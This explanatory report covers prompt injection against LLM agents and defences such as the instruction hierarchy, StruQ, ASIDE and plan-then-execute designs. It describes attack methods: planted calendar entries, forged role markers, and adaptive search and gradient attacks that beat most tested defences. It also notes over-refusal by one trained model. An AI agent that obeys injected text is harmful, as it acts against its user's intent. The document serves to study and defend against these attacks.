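# Separating reasoning, tool use and data in LLM agents: security effects and evidence

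## How an agent mixes instructions, tool calls and data

An LLM agent is a large language model that works in a loop, calling software tools and reading their results until it returns a final answer. The tools might search the web, read a calendar, send an email or move money. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, since anyone can put up a web page or send an email. This text can change what the agent does next. When an attacker plants text to do this, security researchers call it *prompt injection*.

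An ordinary agent handles the user's request, the choice of tools and outside text all in one place. One family of defences separates them by changing the software around the language model, without changing the model itself. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They think careful design may keep an agent secure even when its model remains easy to fool.

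### One task, three passes through the model

In a task from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant can read and write a user's calendar and email. The user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe.

Ordinary software first assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. The context holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, and the user's request. The agents that Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* may also add chat history, user preferences and notes from long-term memory.

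The model then returns text, which may include commentary, with a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, in this case the calendar tool and today's date. The model cannot carry out this request. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, developer documentation for the Claude models, says that the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer's software (or, for some tools, Anthropic's servers) reads the request, queries the calendar and receives a list of entries.

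Next the software appends the model's reply and the calendar entries to the original messages as text, and sends everything to the model in a new request. On the second pass the model composes the email and returns a request to send it to John Doe. The software sends the email and appends a confirmation, and on the third pass the model produces a closing message for the user. Pirch and colleagues summarize the whole procedure as a short algorithm that starts with a message list containing the system and user prompts. The algorithm then feeds the list to the model, appends the output, runs any tool call in it and appends the result, repeating these steps until the task is finished or the agent reaches a step limit.

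Each message in an agent's conversation has a role (system, user, assistant or tool), so the messages look separate to a developer. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that a template turns the conversation into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Special tokens mark where each message starts and which role it has, and nothing else in the architecture keeps the messages apart. The same attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates tokens to one another) handles the user's request and data such as calendar entries. Developers train models to give the roles different weight, which helps but does not guarantee that the model will keep instructions and data separate.

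### What the shared context ties together

The most obvious coupling is between data and instructions. An agent should act on the user's request and report a calendar entry, yet both are English sentences in the same sequence. Pirch and colleagues found this arrangement in all four agents they tested, including OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, and IronClaw, whose developers made security a main goal.

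Tool descriptions also affect planning. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows that the company's API builds a system prompt from the tool definitions and any system prompt the developer supplies. The guide calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in tool performance, and advises developers to state when the model should and should not use a tool. Microsoft's documentation for its Semantic Kernel toolkit says that function descriptions also go in the system message for OpenAI's models. A description therefore both documents the tool and instructs the model, so whoever writes it can influence the agent's plan. That is harmless while the developer writes every description, but less so once an agent loads tools from strangers, who can poison the descriptions.

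Every tool result stays in the message list, so it can affect every later call. Users often want this. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a task in which the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a Slack workspace and says that her email address is on her website. The agent can do this only if the web page can affect its next call. But a tool result can also affect the agent for longer than anyone intended. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that if a user gives an agent several tasks without clearing the context, planted text could have no effect until a later task gives the agent the tools the attacker needs.

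Each of these couplings exists because it makes the agent more useful, not because of a programming mistake, so separating the coupled parts tends to make the agent less useful.

Two terms from software engineering help describe what an attacker can do. *Control flow* is which tool calls the agent makes, in what order and under what conditions. *Data flow* is which values reach which tool arguments, conditions and outputs. In the schedule task, the control flow is "read the calendar, then send an email". Data flows from the calendar entries into the body of the email, and from the user's request into the recipient field. In an ordinary agent, the model decides both control flow and data flow again on every pass, after reading everything in the context.

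### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" comes from *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), which the software developer Simon Willison published in September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, stopped translating when the text it was given to translate contained an instruction. Willison saw this as a security hole because programmers were already building products by adding user input to a fixed prompt.

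Goodside's case is *direct* prompt injection, in which the person typing the input is the attacker and the input overrides the developer's instructions. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker places text in data that the agent will read later, so that the agent acts against an innocent user's intentions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, where text on a web page could steer the model even when it was invisible to the person viewing the page. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. The comparison fits agents especially well because their output can trigger real actions.

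Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use "prompt injection" for both, and some cases fall between the two, such as when a user copies text from an attacker's website and pastes it into the request. Jailbreaking is different because, as Hofer and colleagues describe it, the user is typically the adversary and wants the model to produce content that its safety training forbids.

Work on indirect injection usually starts from the same trust assumptions, which Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) set out in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. The developer and the user are trusted, and the agent software, the tools and the services behind the tools are not malicious and work as intended. The attacker cannot change the system prompt or the user's request, but can write content that a tool will later fetch, such as a product review or an email, so tool results are not trusted.

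Model developers assume much the same ranking. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a document on how its models should behave, gives instructions from the platform, developers and users different levels of authority. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes its rule that models must treat any instructions inside tool outputs as information. Nothing in the token sequence enforces this rule.

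Choi and colleagues also put the attack into symbols. Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_T$ the trusted part of the data and $D_U$ the untrusted part, and let $D_A$ be the text that the attacker adds to $D_U$. An injected instruction works when

$$\mathrm{LLM}(I,(D_T,\,D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I \,\|\, D_A,(D_T,\,D_U)).$$

The left side is the input the model receives, with the attacker's text inside the untrusted data. On the right, the same text is placed among the instructions. If the two outputs are nearly the same, the agent has treated data as an instruction.

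The split between $D_T$ and $D_U$ also matters because a single tool result can contain both. In an email result, the mail service fills in the sender's address ($D_T$), and the attacker writes the subject and body ($D_U$). Choi and colleagues describe attacks in which the agent mistakes text in $D_U$ for part of $D_T$, such as a sentence in the body for a record of who sent the message. The agent then continues the user's task with the wrong facts.

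### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old and well-understood attack on databases. A carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command written in SQL. A visitor who types SQL where the site expects a name can change the command and even delete a table.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder and passes the visitor's text separately, so the database treats whatever the visitor types as a value. SQL has a formal grammar, which lets a parser (a program that works out the structure of a text from its grammar) tell exactly where the command ends and the value begins.

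In that first post, Willison wished for the same thing in language models: one parameter for instructions and another for data. He soon added that an OpenAI model already had separate fields for instruction and input, and that text in the input field could still take over the model. By April 2023 he thought the separation was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, on current architectures. It is difficult because both fields become tokens in one sequence, and English grammar doesn't mark whether a sentence is an order to obey or text to summarise. Punctuation doesn't reliably separate them either. A parser for a data format such as JSON either accepts a quotation mark as the end of a field or rejects it, but Choi and colleagues stress that a model interprets such marks only probabilistically.

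Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, quotes the programmer glyph, who argues that fixes for classic injection bugs work because those bugs are syntax errors, whereas a prompt has no formal syntax. On testing, Willison concludes that a filter that stops 99% of attacks leaves a gap that somebody will eventually find, and that each new version of the model may interpret the same prompt differently.

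The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a similar view in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that a language model only ever predicts the next token, so prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection can be. He prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", a privileged component that someone without its privileges can persuade to misuse them. He says designers should rely on ordinary, deterministic software to constrain what the system can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP, still called the problem architectural and unsolved.

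Parsers still have some use here because an agent's tool calls have a formal grammar, even though the text it reads does not. A tool call is a structured request with a tool name and named arguments, and ordinary software must parse it before it has any effect. At that point software can check, refuse or replace the call without interpreting any English.

### The planted calendar entry

Suppose an attacker has written one entry in the user's calendar, perhaps by sending a meeting invitation. The user again asks the agent to send today's schedule to John Doe. When the agent reads the calendar, the attacker's entry enters the context along with the real ones. Two things can then go wrong.

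The agent may mistake the text of the entry for a request from the user and make tool calls the user never asked for, such as searching the inbox and forwarding a private message to the attacker. This is an attack on control flow. A design has *control-flow integrity* if it prevents untrusted data from adding, removing or reordering tool calls except as the plan allows.

The attacker's calendar entry can also alter the email to John Doe when the agent makes only the two calls it should. The entry influences how the model writes up the day, so the email may omit a real meeting or contain a link that the user never put there. This is a *data-flow attack*, which leaves the planned calls in place and corrupts the values they use (or the branch they take, when the plan has conditions). Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use this example to make the point that if the agent fixes its two calls before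 it reads the calendar, the planted entry cannot add another call but can still change the body of the email arbitrarily.

How much an attacker can do with the altered email depends on where each value in it comes from. In the paper's example, the plan already contains John Doe's address, so the attacker cannot change who receives the message. If the agent instead looked up the address in the calendar, a false entry could send the whole schedule to a stranger, again without an added tool call.

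A false calendar entry becomes an injection when its text changes how the agent handles the other entries or the message as a whole. If an attacker only adds an invented meeting at noon and the agent copies it faithfully, the calendar is wrong, but the agent has not mistaken data for instructions.

### How AgentDojo tests an agent

To compare defences, researchers need many such situations and a way to score them. Much of this research uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released in 2024. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through it.

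AgentDojo simulates four workplaces, each with its own data (emails, bank transactions and so on) and tools that read or change that data. A *user task* is a legitimate request, such as paying a bill. An *injection task* is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task in a workplace with every injection task there, so the number of cases is a simple product. These are the numbers for the first version:

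| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Hofer and colleagues report that later additions have brought the total above 900. The simulated data contains placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and the benchmark fills them with the attack text. Each user task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, which helps the designers place the attack where the agent will look.

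After each run, ordinary code inspects the state of the simulated workplace to check, for example, whether money was transferred or an email was sent. Some earlier benchmarks used a language model to do the scoring. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the model judging it.

Three numbers come out of it:

- *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present.
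- *Utility under attack* is the share of cases in which the agent completes the user task, with an attack present, and does nothing harmful on the side.
- *Targeted attack success rate* is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal comes about.

Utility under attack and attack success rate need not add up to 100%. Suppose the injection task in the calendar example is to forward a private message. An agent that sends the schedule and also forwards the message counts toward the attack success rate but not toward utility. An agent that stops before doing either counts toward neither figure.

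This is why an attack success rate means little without a utility figure beside it. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker models often fail at the attacker's task just as they fail at the user's. An attack also counts as successful only if the agent completes every part of it. In one travel case, the attacker wants the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal information. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, never did both, though it often did one.

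The attack success rate depends on the attack as much as on the agent. Against GPT-4o without added defences, AgentDojo's standard attack text succeeded in 47.7% of cases when it named the model and the user correctly, and in 23.7% when it got the model's name wrong. A low rate may therefore only mean that the attack was weak. For this reason, Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that new attacks can be added, including *adaptive attacks*, which the attacker revises in response to the defence. They sometimes run several attacks on each case and count the case as a success for the attacker if any of them works.

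The benchmark is better at detecting added calls than altered emails. Debenedetti and colleagues' example attacker goals are all actions: sending a code, posting a link, booking a hotel and transferring money. If the agent sent a corrupted summary to the right person, it would show up, if at all, as a failed user task. They acknowledge a related weakness in isolation defences. For example, when a user asks for a hotel recommendation, the text of one listing could make the model choose that hotel every time.

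## Separating instructions from data inside the model

The chat template marks which part of an agent's context came from the developer, the user or a tool, but the model may still act on any of it. The most direct remedy would be a model that keeps the parts separate by itself, so that it acts on the user's request and treats a calendar entry only as information, even if the entry contains instructions. Researchers have changed the prompt, the training and the network itself to get closer to such a model.

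### The separation score

To tell whether these changes work, researchers need a way to measure separation. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that involves no attacker. The researchers add a *probe*, a short, unrelated instruction, to a task and some data. They run the model once with the probe among the instructions, where the model should follow it, and once with the probe in the data, where it should not.

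In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a disappointing product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. A model that follows the probe will produce the word "murder", which almost certainly won't appear if the model treats the probe as part of the text to analyse. The paper's term for such a word is a *witness*, and a simple text search can find it.

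Let $s$ be the task, $d$ the data, $x$ the probe and $w$ the witness. Let $y^I$ be the output when the model receives $s+x$ as instructions and $d$ as data, and $y^D$ the output when it receives $s$ as instructions and $x+d$ as data. Over a set of $n$ such items, the separation score is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{sep}}=\frac{\text{number of items with } w \text{ in } y^I \text{ but not in } y^D}{\text{number of items with } w \text{ in } y^I}.$$

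The denominator leaves out items where the model failed to follow the probe even when it was among the instructions. Zverev and colleagues therefore also report what they call utility, the share of all $n$ items with the witness in $y^I$. This measure covers only simple questions with one-word answers and is much narrower than an agent's utility on AgentDojo.

Suppose a test has 100 items. The model produces the witness in 80 of them when the probe is among the instructions, and in 60 of those 80 when the probe is in the data. It separated instructions from data in the other 20 of the 80, so its separation score is 25% and its utility is 80%. A weak model might produce the witness in only 10 items when the probe is among the instructions, and in one of those 10 when the probe is in the data. Its separation score would be 90%, but mostly because it is poor at following instructions wherever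 they appear.

Zverev and colleagues tested nine models of the time on a set of 9,160 items they had built. Without special prompting, scores ranged from 13.3% for Microsoft's Phi-3 to 73.2% for Google's small Gemma-2B. More capable models did not do better. GPT-4 scored 20.8% and the older GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%, perhaps because a stronger model is better able to both do the task and answer the probe.

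These scores slightly understate how well the models separate instructions from data, because the experiment put the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message, and developers train models to obey users. The probes are also harmless questions that nobody has tuned to fool the model, so the score measures ordinary confusion, and a high score doesn't show that a model can resist an attacker.

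### Marks in the prompt

The easiest methods to apply change only the input text. *Spotlighting* puts special marks around a stretch of text, and the prompt explains how the model should treat the text inside them. *Prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the untrusted data, so the model reads the real task last.

Zverev and colleagues tried a set of prompt templates of this kind and kept the best one for each model. GPT-4's separation score rose from 20.8% to 95.3%, and its utility rose too. They warn that GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it helped write the test items. GPT-4 still followed hundreds of probes that it should have ignored. Across the seven smaller models, the average score rose only from 37.5% to 52.6%, and Gemma-7B did not improve at all.

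The marks are text in the same sequence as everything else. An attacker who can guess them can write them into a web page, and the model may then treat the text that follows as outside the data. The prompt's explanation of the marks is also just another instruction, and the model may follow a more forcefully worded one instead.

### The instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compare an ordinary language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. The OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize system messages, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, and finally tool outputs. Their method changes only the training examples and keeps the input format the same.

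The model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the purpose of higher-ranked ones. If a developer sets up a car-sales chatbot and a user asks it to speak Spanish, the model should comply because the request fits the developer's purpose. Wallace and colleagues call such an instruction *aligned*, whereas telling the chatbot to become a gardening assistant is *misaligned*.

For aligned instructions, a compound request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" was split into pieces placed at different ranks, and the model was trained to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For misaligned instructions, it was trained to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. For web browsing, a second model was trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) to write instructions into search results that would confuse the first. The first model then learned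 to give its original answer anyway.

Adding the hierarchy examples to the training improved robustness by up to 63% compared with the same training without them, with the largest gain against attacks that try to extract the system prompt. Robustness also improved by up to 34% against kinds of attack that Wallace and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training, including injections through tools other than the browser. This suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of bad phrases. Its scores on standard capability tests were about the same. However, it refused more often when a harmless request resembled an attack, and Wallace and colleagues expected that it was still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

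*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Jia and colleagues that also found gaps in the hierarchy, this time on GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model. Existing attacks that were not tuned against the defence scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where 1 means that every attack works.

The rule itself also conflicts with some legitimate tasks. Wallace and colleagues trained their model never to follow instructions that it finds while browsing or using tools, and described this as a simplification for a first version. But people do ask agents to read a message and carry out the instructions in it. The legitimate instruction is then in the data, and the model has to guess which sentences the user would endorse. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that extends AgentDojo with adaptive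 attacks, attacks succeeded much more often on tasks where the user names no action and defers to the content.

Teaching a model to trust roles also makes the role labels more useful to an attacker, because the better the model has learned the hierarchy, the more influence it gives to text with the wrong label. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points to attacks that forge the template's role markers inside tool output, so that the model mistakes a tool result for a message from a more privileged source. Developers also have more kinds of sources to rank than the original scheme allowed for. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five levels. It notes that earlier published recipes had no more than three or four, and that none made the training penalty depend on how serious a violation was.

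### StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ, which Chen and colleagues released in 2024, applies a simpler rule. The software puts instructions and data in separate blocks marked by special tokens, and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) teaches the model to follow instructions only in the instruction block. Wallace and colleagues note that StruQ teaches a model to ignore every instruction in the data, whereas their instruction hierarchy teaches it to follow some of them. StruQ's rule suits a program that summarises or translates documents, where nothing in the document should be treated as an instruction.

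SecAlign, from some of the same researchers, uses *preference optimisation*, which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same input to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. A later version, Meta SecAlign, is also meant for agents. Zverev and colleagues used preference optimisation in their 2024 experiments too, with pairs in which one answer ignored the probe and the other followed it.

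Fine-tuning of this sort can separate instructions from data very well on a fixed test. In the 2024 experiments, it raised the average separation score of the seven smaller models from 37.5% to 95.5%. But their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%, and one model, Llama-2, dropped from 83.3% to 16.5% because it had become less likely to follow the probes even where it should have. Zverev and colleagues concluded that a real solution may require a different architecture, and several of them later tried one.

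### ASIDE

A language model first turns each token into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents it. The word "send" gets the same embedding whether the user typed it or a stranger put it in an email, so the network must infer from context where the word came from. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives the word a different embedding in each case.

Instruction tokens keep their usual embedding. For data tokens, the model splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a,b)$ becomes $(-b,a)$. The same word therefore has a different embedding in data than in instructions, with the same length but at right angles to the original. The rotation is fixed and adds no trainable parameters, though the model needs some fine-tuning to work with it. The surrounding software decides which text is data. An email client, for instance,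 would label every incoming email as data, and nothing an attacker wrote in the email could prevent the rotation.

Zverev and colleagues compared ASIDE with ordinary models that had the same fine-tuning, special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining which part was which. None of the training examples contained attacks. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Qwen3 8B's score, for example, rose from 45.3% to 71.4%. Utility stayed close to that of the ordinary models except for Mistral 7B, which followed far fewer of the probes placed among its instructions but did slightly better on a separate test of answer quality.

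Two further experiments help explain the gain. In the first, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly from the first layer of an ASIDE model, whereas in ordinary models the difference became clear only after several layers. An earlier method called ISE, which adds a learned offset to data embeddings instead of rotating them, also began with perfect accuracy, but in later layers the distinction faded to about the level seen in ordinary models. In the second experiment, Zverev and colleagues gave the probe tokens in the data their usual instruction embeddings and changed nothing else. The model followed the probes almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation was responsible for the gain.

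Averaged across models, the success rate of fixed injection attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of instructions hidden in ordinary text, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on a harder one. The experiments used small open models and single exchanges, with one instruction and one block of data. The separation is harder to apply in an agent, because after reading an email the agent writes text that depends on it, and it isn't obvious whether the model should treat that text as instruction or data on its next pass.

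### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Most tests so far used fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks.

The attacks by Nasr and colleagues all repeat a loop in which the attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them against the defended system and uses the best to propose new ones. In the *search* attack, a language model rewrites earlier attempts after seeing how the target responded. In the *reinforcement learning* attack, the attacking model is also trained to make better proposals. A *gradient* attack uses the target's internal numbers to choose which tokens to change. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked defended agents for $20,000 in prizes.

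| Defence | Method | Aimed at | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt | Injection | Above 95% |
| RPO | Optimised prompt | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Injection | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | Injection | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filter | Injection | Above 90% |
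| PromptGuard | Filter | Injection | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Injection | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Injection | Above 80% |
| MELON | Hidden check | Injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The six prompt and training defences rely on the model to behave correctly. The four filters are separate models that classify text as safe or unsafe. Data Sentinel and MELON look for an injection by running a test the attacker isn't supposed to know about. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the tool results, and raises an alarm if the agent still makes the same tool calls. Neither the instruction hierarchy nor ASIDE was among the twelve defences.

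Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Nasr and colleagues themselves measured rates as low as 1% for the two prompt defences against injection, and Meta SecAlign's developers had reported 2%. The rates in the table come from several benchmarks, so they don't rank the defences against each other. (Data Sentinel's figure is how accurately the model performed the attacker's task in place of the user's.)

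The successful attacks help explain why the defences failed. Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, so the attackers presented their own goal as a step the task required. With StruQ, the model usually treated data as rules from the developer. The filters let through text that read like an ordinary office procedure. A stricter filter could catch such text only by also blocking a lot of innocent text. One attack on Data Sentinel redefined the terms of the user's task instead of telling the model to abandon it, so the model treated the altered task as the user's. It's hard to say whether such a definition is an instruction or data, but a defence that depends on separating the two has to classify it.

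StruQ and SecAlign have also failed in other researchers' tests. Narisetty and colleagues cite work by Jia and colleagues in which gradient attacks reached a success value of about 1.00 against StruQ and 0.88 against SecAlign on one benchmark. On another benchmark, the value for SecAlign was lower, at 0.46.

Nasr and colleagues see a parallel with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect against new ones. Generating new attacks against the classifier throughout its training did help, but only against the kinds of attack included. So better training may still make models considerably harder to fool. But testing can't prove that a model is safe, because it only shows that a particular group of attackers with a particular budget failed to break it.

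These attackers had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked the filters they could see the filter's confidence score after every attempt, so their results may overstate the risk from weaker attackers. Ma and colleagues tested an attacker who sees only whether an attack succeeded and gets few attempts. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but this attacker still succeeded in 28.0% of cases, well below the 71% above.

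### One attempt and a hundred

Developers also measure how often injections succeed against their own models. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, one of its earlier models, in coding environments. Attacks from Shade, an adaptive testing system made by Gray Swan, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

A rate of 4.7% sounds low, but an attacker doesn't have to stop after one try. If every attempt had an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

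$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p=0.047$, this gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rate is fairly close to that for ten attempts but much lower for a hundred, probably because some test cases fail within a few attempts and others almost never do. Narisetty and colleagues describe the failure rate as climbing toward certainty, but three data points can't establish that. Still, a model that withstands one attempt 95% of the time and a hundred attempts only 37% of the time offers little protection against a persistent attacker.

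An attacker can also make many attempts with little effort, by sending a hundred emails or putting one text on a page that thousands of agents will read. If 10,000 agents read it and 1% follow its instructions, the attack affects a hundred users. Those users can't know beforehand that they will be affected, because the model gives no warning when it treats data as an instruction.

A counterargument is that reducing the number of incidents is still worthwhile. Most people who plant text on a web page won't run a search algorithm against one particular model, and many will probably reuse public attacks. A defence like Meta SecAlign could prevent nearly all the harm from those attacks. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, and Narisetty and colleagues accept in-model defences as one layer among several.

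These methods can also leave a model about as useful as before. The instruction hierarchy barely changed standard capabilities, and neither did ASIDE for most models. However, fine-tuning reduced utility in the 2024 experiments, and Nasr and colleagues found that filters flagged more innocent text than the other defences did. When a developer can make a model more resistant with little loss of utility, there is no good reason not to.

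How far to rely on such a model depends on how much harm a single failure could do. One misleading summary in a thousand may be tolerable, but one stolen bank transfer in a thousand payments probably isn't. Control-flow integrity requires that untrusted data cannot add a tool call, and a model that usually ignores planted instructions doesn't meet that standard. Wallace and colleagues present the hierarchy as a complement to safeguards outside the model, such as asking the user to approve an action. Zverev and colleagues suggest combining ASIDE with systems that control what an agent's software will let it do.

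## Fixing the plan before any untrusted data is read

An ordinary agent chooses each tool call after reading everything in its context, including text that an attacker may have written. If the agent instead chooses all its calls before reading untrusted data, such as calendar entries, an instruction planted in that data cannot add a call. This protection holds even if the model obeys every instruction it reads, because ordinary software allows only the calls chosen earlier.

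Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe three designs that work this way. They differ in how much the agent can use what its tools return.

### The action selector

An action selector uses the model only to translate the user's request into a choice from a fixed menu of actions. Software carries out the chosen action and shows the result to the user, but never passes it back to the model. A customer service chatbot might have three actions: fetch a link to the customer's last order, point the customer to the password settings, or point them to the payment settings. An action can also be a template, such as a prewritten database query with blanks that the model fills in from the request.

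An outsider who writes text into a web page or a database can't influence which action the model chooses, because none of that text reaches the model. The outsider can still make the result wrong, so the customer might see a false delivery date. The user's request does reach the model, so the user might trick it into choosing a different action, but only one from the menu. The harm is therefore limited to what the most dangerous action on the menu can do.

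An action selector can't handle the first section's example of emailing the day's schedule to John Doe unless the developer has already written an action that emails a calendar to a given address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest an action selector for two of the ten applications they work through: the customer service chatbot and an assistant that finds and moves files.

### A fixed list of calls

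In *plan-then-execute*, the model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then outputs an ordered list of calls. It leaves a blank wherever an argument depends on a result it doesn't have yet. For the schedule task, the first call reads today's calendar, and the second sends an email to John Doe's address with the body left blank. The model then reads the calendar and fills in the body.

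If the planted calendar entry leads the model to request an inbox search, the software doesn't run the search because it isn't on the list. This gives the agent control-flow integrity, but the attacker can still change the body of the email.

Other blanks in the plan can be more dangerous than the body of an email. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who chooses the bank account number, so that the agent makes exactly the planned calls but pays the attacker.

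Fixing the plan first protects only against what the agent reads later. Poisoned tool descriptions and text that the user pastes into the request reach the planner, so they can still change the plan. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend combining the design with other controls, such as giving each task only the tools it needs and running any generated code in a sandbox.

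### A program with branches

*Code-then-execute* replaces the list with a program. The model reads the same inputs as before, but now it writes code that can call tools and can also call a second model that has no tools. For the schedule task, the program might be:

```
entries = read_calendar(today)
text = ask_model("Format this as a schedule", entries)
send_email(to="john.doe@company.com", body=text)
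```

Software called an interpreter then runs the program line by line. When it runs the middle line, the second model reads the planted entry, which can change `text` however the attacker likes. The entry can't change the address or add a fourth line, so for this task the attacker can do the same damage as with a fixed list.

A program is more useful when the user's request contains a condition. Suppose the user adds, "and if my afternoon is free, offer him a meeting at three." The planner can write both cases in advance, and the interpreter chooses between them after reading the calendar. An attacker can't add a new branch, but can select any branch whose condition depends on data they control. For example, a false calendar entry at three o'clock would stop the agent from offering the meeting.

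Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried this design on websites in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*. Their agent, Baya, writes a Python program before it visits the site and tests the program against simulated responses. To put the highest-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200 in the user's cart, the program can retrieve, filter and sort the products without a model. It does need a model to find out which reviewers thought the ear cups were too small, because people describe that problem in many ways. That model returns data and can't act on the site.

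A planner can only write such a program if it knows beforehand which operations the site offers, and websites rarely document these well. The forum software in the tests offered only 16 official operations, enough for a third of the forum tasks. Chow and colleagues therefore wrote a list of operations for each site by hand, and filled the gaps with scripts that operate a browser.

On 581 tasks without attacks, Baya completed 77.8%, an ordinary agent with the same operations and a browser completed 66.7%, and an agent with only a browser completed 55.1%. On a separate benchmark called WASP, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Baya, 16.2% against the ordinary agent with the same operations, and 25.5% against the browser-only agent. Baya's higher completion rate is surprising because it can't look at the site before planning, but Chow and colleagues had removed tasks with vague instructions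 and let Baya revise a failed program up to three times. Baya also took nearly four times as long as the ordinary agent with the same operations. The attack templates were fixed, and the researchers didn't try to prevent attacks that only change the outcome of a planned action, such as text that makes the agent buy a counterfeit product.

### Tasks that can't be planned

For some requests, the steps depend on untrusted data. Chow and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to open the inbox, find the email from the boss and do whatever it says. A planner can't list the tool calls without reading the email. A plan to "carry out the email's instructions" would give the email's author control of the agent, which the design is supposed to prevent. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) likewise concludes that an agent can't safely complete the request "follow the instructions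 on screen", because untrusted content defines the whole task.

The user has asked the agent to obey text that somebody else wrote. The agent can either do that or refuse, so better planning wouldn't help here.

Other tasks look similar but are easier to plan. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to the necessary channels, using details in a message from Bob. The planner can write the steps without having the name or the channels. Its program can extract them from the message, send the invitation and add her to each channel. An attacker who could alter Bob's message could still get the wrong person invited.

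Long tasks pose a different problem because things go wrong along the way. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) describes an agent that has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service. The plan uses an address that the company has since retired, and the service replies that the address is gone. A useful agent would look up the new address and adjust the plan, but an agent with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed call.

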